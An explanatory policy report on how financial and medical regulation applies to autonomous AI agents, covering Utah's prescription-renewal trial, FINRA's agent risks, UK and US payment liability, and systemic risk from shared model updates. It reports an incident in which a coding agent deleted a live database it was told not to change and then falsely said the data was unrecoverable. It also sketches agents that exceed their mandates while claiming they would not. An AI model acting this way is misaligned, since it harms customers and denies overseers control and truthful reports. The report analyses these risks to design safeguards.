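There is also little evidence of benefit so far. The Office has heard that patients like renewing at any hour and in several languages, but it plans to measure most benefits in later phases. Doctronic cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Its chief executive attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which includes cost as well as expired refills, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

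Utah cannot waive federal law, and the contract leaves Doctronic subject to it. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends partly on the FDA continuing to hold back, since it could decide the software is a medical device.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that by October the state's trials also included Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The Office has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Mello has warned of such "scope creep", in which approval of one limited use quickly leads to a much larger role for AI. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown its system is safe.

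Other states have the legal means to run similar trials. Arizona and Texas have AI sandboxes, Wyoming has been preparing one, and a Delaware committee was drafting legislation for another, according to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*. Doctronic has talked with Arizona and Wyoming, but neither state appears to have authorised AI renewals.

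## What the existing duties can and cannot do for AI agents

If Utah's trial reaches its last phase, doctors will go from approving every renewal to checking a monthly sample. Banks, brokers and insurers could make the same change with payments, trades and policies. Their duties developed around a person who makes each decision, or at least sees it before it takes effect, and are harder to apply the less that person is involved.

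### The five human roles

The autonomy spectrum sorts systems by what they leave for the human to do. Mills adapted it from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng and colleagues, which treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the model's capability. Developers can make a very capable model wait for approval at every step or let a crude one act alone.

| Human role | What the AI does | Mills's example | A product in that position |
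| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Helps on request | Explains an account's features | A bank chatbot that explains a fee |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the person | Compares savings products while the person refines the search | Go.Compare's app in ChatGPT, where users change their details and re-run quotes |
| Consultant | Leads the work and recommends | Builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences | NatWest's trial of a tool that investigates complaints, if staff decide the outcome |
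| Approver | Prepares an action and waits for permission | Prepares a transfer | Doctronic's renewals in Phase 1 |
| Observer | Acts within agreed limits and logs what it did | Executes approved actions for later review | A robo-adviser that rebalances a portfolio without asking |

The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported the NatWest trial and a Lloyds pilot for the bank's employees. China is much further ahead. Alipay handled 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week of February 2026, according to Mills, though that figure does not show how many a person approved first.

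Robo-advisers' clients have left investment decisions to the service for more than a decade. Existing rules work for this arrangement because a licensed firm manages the portfolio, usually with a fixed formula and a short list of funds that an examiner can check. An agent built on a language model chooses its own steps, which may change from one day to the next.

Mills finds that the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work well until the human becomes an approver. The rules on operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep its services running, get harder to apply even when the human is an operator, because many firms already depend on the same few AI suppliers.

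### FINRA's list of agent risks

FINRA names six risks that are particular to agents. The examples in the last column imagine an agent with access to a brokerage account.

| Risk | FINRA's concern | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | The agent acts without human approval | It sells a customer's bonds overnight, and she finds out at breakfast |
| Scope and authority | It goes beyond the user's actual or intended authority | Told to raise $5,000 for a tax bill, it also sells a losing fund to reduce the bill |
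| Auditability | Nobody can easily trace a task with many steps | Staff cannot tell which of 30 steps led to the sale |
| Data sensitivity | It stores, discloses or misuses private information | It enters her account number on an outside website |
| Domain knowledge | A general-purpose agent lacks specialist knowledge | It buys the losing fund back within 30 days, so she cannot deduct the loss yet |
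| Rewards | A badly designed training goal leads to harmful choices | Its developer rewarded completed tasks, so it trades when it should have asked a question |

FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions, and how to restrict them. Like its advice on storing prompts, these suggestions are not requirements.

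FINRA staff have since discussed agents with numerous member firms. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, describes six types that firms are beginning to explore: agents for conversation, software development, fraud detection, surveillance of trading and money laundering, process automation, and trade execution. Most of these do not deal with customers directly. Ruppert notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that normal supervision depends on. The publication creates no new requirements.

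### Evidence that agents exceed their authority

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating customers' test databases from their live ones. This was a better remedy than a firmer instruction, because an agent without access to a live database cannot delete it.

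One incident cannot show how often agents overstep, so a bank would have to test its own. The tests need to cover what the agent does as well as how it answers questions, because its answers might not match its actions. For example, it might reply that it would never exceed a customer's limit and then exceed it in the middle of a task. The bank also needs to enforce the limit in conventional software that the model cannot change.

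### Whether the existing rules are enough

Many in the industry think that regulators already have the rules they need. UK Finance (2025), the main trade body for British banks, argued against introducing new regulation or guidance on agents prematurely. The four regulators in the DRCF agree that agents do not fall outside existing regimes, according to Financial Institutions News. The argument rests on three premises:

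1. Duties attach to activities, whoever or whatever performs them.
2. A licensed firm stands behind each agent.
3. Regulators can find breaches and punish them.

If all three are true, any agent that harms a customer leads back to a firm that owed her a duty and can pay.

The premise about activities is the strongest, and it is stronger still for agents. It can be unclear whether a chatbot's sentence about a fund is regulated advice, but a business much more clearly needs authorisation in Britain if it initiates payments from customers' bank accounts, arranges investment deals or manages portfolios at its own discretion. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports the FCA's view that a company cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. The perimeter gap is therefore narrower for agents than for assistants.

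One objection to applying existing duties to AI agents is that some rules describe something a human does. British payment rules usually require customers to prove who they are in two ways, such as a phone and a fingerprint. If an agent logs in as the customer and makes a payment through her bank's website, its maker can argue that she made the payment and the agent was only a tool, like her browser. The FCA could reply by looking at who controls the agent and who profits from it. That reply is strong when a company runs the agent on its own servers, but weak when the customer runs free software on her own laptop, since there may be no business to authorise.

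When a bank offers its own customers an agent, a licensed firm is responsible for the agent and a named senior manager is accountable for it. This is not the case for agents that customers bring with them. Mills points out that the UK has no register of companies that operate agents, so a firm that receives a request from an agent cannot tell whether the agent is genuine or an impersonator.

An AI agent still sends its instructions to a licensed firm, which the existing rules cover. The FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, and to consider whether to accept its payments at all. But the firm sees only the instructions. Suppose an agent moves a woman's savings into a worse account at another bank. Her old bank made a valid payment, and her new bank opened an account that she seemed to want. Neither recommended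 anything, so neither owed her a suitability assessment. A cautious bank could require her to confirm every step herself. Mills expects firms to do this while liability is unclear, but it would remove most of the reason for having an agent.

Breaches by agents should in some ways be easier to find than breaches by people, because software can log every step. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA also plans to automate more of its supervision and intervene sooner. But regulators learn about many problems from complaints, and customers who delegate stop checking. Mills warns that people may suffer losses before they are aware of them. Clients of human fund managers don't watch every trade either, but regular statements partly solve that problem. Statements would also work for agents' reversible mistakes, but would arrive too late if the agent had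 paid a fraudster.

The argument also assumes that whenever customers suffer serious harm, some firm has broken a rule. But a fault in a model that many firms share could harm thousands of people without any of those firms breaking a rule.

### Suitability becomes a continuing duty

Regulation Best Interest generally does not oblige a broker to watch an account after making a recommendation. An agent that trades every week keeps making new decisions that a single check does not cover. American law partly addresses this, because the SEC said in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over an account is acting as an investment adviser, whose fiduciary duty continues between trades.

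Suppose a man tells an agent to invest whatever remains above £1,000 in his current account each month, and in March his salary does not arrive. A human adviser might learn this at the next annual review, but an agent connected to his account could notice the same day, so it could meet a continuing duty better than a person. It could also misread the missing salary, since he may have lost his job or started another that pays a week later. The safest course is to pause and ask him, which also worked well when Bakshi and colleagues tested advice on risk. But if the agent asks about every small change, he will probably start approving requests without reading them.

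### Consent becomes a mandate

Mills reports that one in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them. They would give the agent a mandate, a limited standing permission that they can withdraw, instead of consenting to each action. The mandate might specify the accounts, the permitted payees, the largest single payment, the maximum daily total and an expiry date. The bank would check each request against it.

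Britain has a rough precedent in variable recurring payments, which let a customer authorise a company to take varying sums from a bank account up to set limits. The largest banks must already support them for transfers between a customer's own accounts. Mills thinks today's open banking consent cannot accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks, but these payments come fairly close to doing so.

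Software can only enforce limits it can measure. A customer might tell an agent to switch her car insurance whenever it finds a better policy that saves her at least £50. A program can check the saving, but not whether the policy is better. If the new policy is cheaper because it excludes driving to work, the agent has still met the £50 condition. She would need a suitability duty to enforce the requirement that the policy be better.

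### Transcripts become action logs

An assistant's transcript contains its advice, but an agent's transcript may contain one instruction from January, followed by 200 payments over six months with no further messages. A useful record would show each action, the mandate the agent relied on, the information it had at the time, and the result.

Completed trades and payments already leave records under the ordinary rules. Failed attempts often do not, although they can be the best early warning of a problem. If an agent tries forty times to send £900 against a £500 limit, nobody loses money, but the firm should know about it. The bank's own systems should log attempts, because a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable.

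### Supervision becomes limits and stop controls

A supervisor who reads a 1% sample of an assistant's answers the next morning can correct the assistant before many people have acted on them, but an agent's payments will already have been sent. Supervision of agents therefore has to rely mostly on limits set in advance and a way to stop the agent while it is acting.

The FCA has said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard suggests tying autonomy to the value or risk of a transaction. Mills would also consider whether anyone can reverse the action. That seems right, because a £2,000 transfer between a customer's own accounts is safer than a £200 payment to a stranger.

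On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million under a 2010 rule that requires brokers with direct market access to block erroneous or oversized orders automatically. EU and UK rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

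The Knight case shows that a sector regulator can find and punish a breach under existing rules. But the SEC relied on a rule it had written for automated trading, and there seems to be no similar rule for agents that move consumers' money.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. If it has cancelled a driver's old policy but not yet bought the new one, she is uninsured. The firm should have the agent buy the new policy before cancelling the old one, so that she stays covered whenever the agent is stopped.

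### One faulty update

Suppose a bank lets its customers' agents move £500 at a time, up to 20 times a day. One customer can lose at most £10,000 in a day, and a bank might reasonably accept that. If 100,000 customers use the same agent and its developer releases a faulty update, the ceiling for one day is

£500 × 20 × 100,000 = £1 billion

The actual loss would be smaller, because many people do not keep £10,000 in a current account and few faults would affect everyone. But each payment could still be within the customer's limit.

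A bank can reduce this exposure by capping the total that all agents pay out each day. If agents normally move £50 a day for each customer, the usual daily total is £5 million. A £10 million cap would cut the maximum exposure by 99% and rarely interrupt anyone. A bank that considers only what suits each customer would have no reason to set that cap. Its general duty to control its systems might lead it to do so, but no British rule appears to require such a cap for agents.

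Smaller faults are harder to catch. If the same 100,000 customers were spread across 40 banks that all use one model, each bank would have 2,500 of them and handle up to 50,000 agent payments a day. If 50 of those payments normally go wrong, give or take about 7 by chance, an update that adds 7 more mistakes a day would look like an ordinary bad day at each bank. Across all 40, the update would add 280 mistakes to a usual daily total of 2,000, which varies by only about 45 by chance. Someone who could see the combined figures would notice on the first day, but no single bank can see them.

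Agents could also cause damage without making any mistakes. If 100,000 of them read the same rumour about a small building society and each moved £10,000 somewhere safer, they would withdraw £1 billion in an afternoon, even though each decision might suit its customer. Human advisers might make the same choice, but thousands of them would not make it within the same few minutes.

Mills describes these as system-wide risks that rules for individual firms do not capture, and recommends that the FCA monitor outcomes across firms in near real time. Breeden of the Bank of England has asked how to stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, and Burges Salmon quotes her as adding that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". The FCA can restrict what each bank does, but only the developer can withdraw the update. The critical third parties regime may not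 help, because it is unclear whether it covers a service that runs but gives wrong results.

### When an agent pays more than it should

Suppose a British customer authorises an AI agent to make payments of up to £500 and it sends £5,000. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. Her bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details.

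If the bank held the mandate, she has a strong case for a refund, because her consent covered only payments of up to £500. Her case is much weaker if she told only the agent about the limit and gave it her login. The bank would have received the correct credentials, and could argue that she consented in the agreed way or was grossly negligent in sharing them. If the agent sends £400 to the wrong plumber, the payment is probably authorised, even though she never intended it. FINRA's phrase "actual or intended scope" covers this mistake, but the refund rule may not.

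British banks must reimburse most customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer. Freshfields (2026) explains that the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000, and warns that their total exposure could be significant if a similar approach covered AI agents. The present scheme assumes that the fraudster deceived the customer, so it is unclear whether customers qualify when only their agent was deceived.

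The American rules are less favourable to her. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. Under the official commentary, if a consumer gives a card to a relative or colleague who then spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person no longer has permission.

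A bank would say that an agent is like the relative. The customer could object that software is not a "person" under the rule, but this does not help her much, because either she made the transfer herself using a tool, so it was not unauthorised, or the company behind the agent made it, and that company resembles the relative. Her argument is strongest when the bank gave the agent its own payment credential with a $500 limit. She never handed over her card or password, and a bank that let $5,000 through its own limit has arguably made an error that Regulation E requires it to correct. Credit cards generally offer more protection, capping liability for unauthorised use at $50. But the cap does not apply if whoever used the card had apparent authority, and an agent holding her card details may well seem to have it.

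Courts do not appear to have settled these questions for AI agents. In Britain, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports, the Treasury has acknowledged that the payments framework was not designed with autonomous AI in mind. The Treasury's consultation, which closed on 6 October, asked whether the concepts of authentication, consent and liability are still adequate. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects new rules on consent and a clear allocation of liability. Companies are also writing their own terms. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* notes that American Express introduced purchase protection for agent transactions in April 2026, the first from a card scheme. American Express offers this protection voluntarily and can withdraw it.

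### The building blocks of agentic finance

Mills distinguishes agentic payments from agentic finance, in which an agent also looks for products, manages debts and makes claims. The Review lists six things that agentic finance needs.

| Building block | What agents need | What the UK lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The customer's goals, facts about products and accounts, and a record of results | A common format for finances scattered across many providers |
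| Identity | Proof of which customer an agent acts for and who operates it | Any official definition or register of agents |
| Authorisation | A limited, revocable mandate that firms can check in real time | A standard form of mandate |
| Payments | A way to pay on permission given in advance | Rules that do not assume a human approver |
| Liability | A settled answer about who pays for a loss | Such an answer |
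| Supervision and audit | A trace of each action, its authority and its result | Common standards for the trace |

Mills thinks they have to work together. A bank that can identify an agent but does not know who would pay for its mistakes will still ask the customer to approve everything. Private standards cover only parts of the problem. The Model Context Protocol, for example, is an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, and the payment companies Stripe and Square support it. Mills finds that it lacks strong identity guarantees, clear mandates and strong audit standards because its designers meant it for general use. The card and technology companies' methods for verifying agents are also incompatible, which favours large firms that can afford to support several.

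The proposed remedy is a trusted agent protocol, a common set of rules that an agent would have to follow to deal with financial firms. For example, a customer might sign a mandate to pay her energy bills, up to £500 each, until next December. Her agent would present its identity and the mandate with every request. The bank would confirm that the payee is an energy company, the amount is within the limit and she has not revoked the permission, then pay and record all of it. If she complained, everyone could see from the record whether the payment fell within the mandate.

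The Review offers four ways to develop one: a dedicated protocol for financial firms, standards within open finance (the plan to let customers share their financial data between providers), work with international bodies, or a joint project by British regulators covering the whole economy. It recommends the open finance standards, possibly alongside a dedicated protocol, but says that open finance may mature more slowly than the agents.

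A protocol like this would bring the premise about licensed firms much closer to the truth if it required a responsible company behind each agent. It would also make breaches easier to prove. But it would not show whether a payment or a policy was a good choice, and a faulty update could cause agents to send thousands of requests that pass every check.

The FCA has taken up part of the idea. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, and Albu adds that a policy sprint with firms and technology providers will follow. The Treasury calls a trust framework for agentic payments a "high" priority, according to Pinsent Masons. The FCA's power to act alone is limited, since it has declined to advocate new legislation and some of the obstacles are in the payment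 regulations themselves. Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the FCA would consider whether agentic payments need a change in regulation, which went further than its position in other areas.

### Guidance from Singapore

Singapore has published some of the most specific official guidance on agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which oversees the technology sector, issued the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, partly by restricting the tools and data it can use. It also recommends that they make named people responsible, require human approval at important points, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do.

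After the damage, Replit began restricting access in advance. The framework also advises organisations to choose approval checkpoints carefully, because people asked to approve too often may stop paying attention.

The framework is voluntary and covers every industry, so a bank that ignored it would not break a financial rule. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses the banks, proposed its own guidelines on AI risk, which cover agents. Under the proposal, firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. An agent that pays bills unsupervised would rate high on reliance even if its model were simple. Each firm would assess only its own systems, so 40 banks could each rate the same model correctly without knowing that they shared it.
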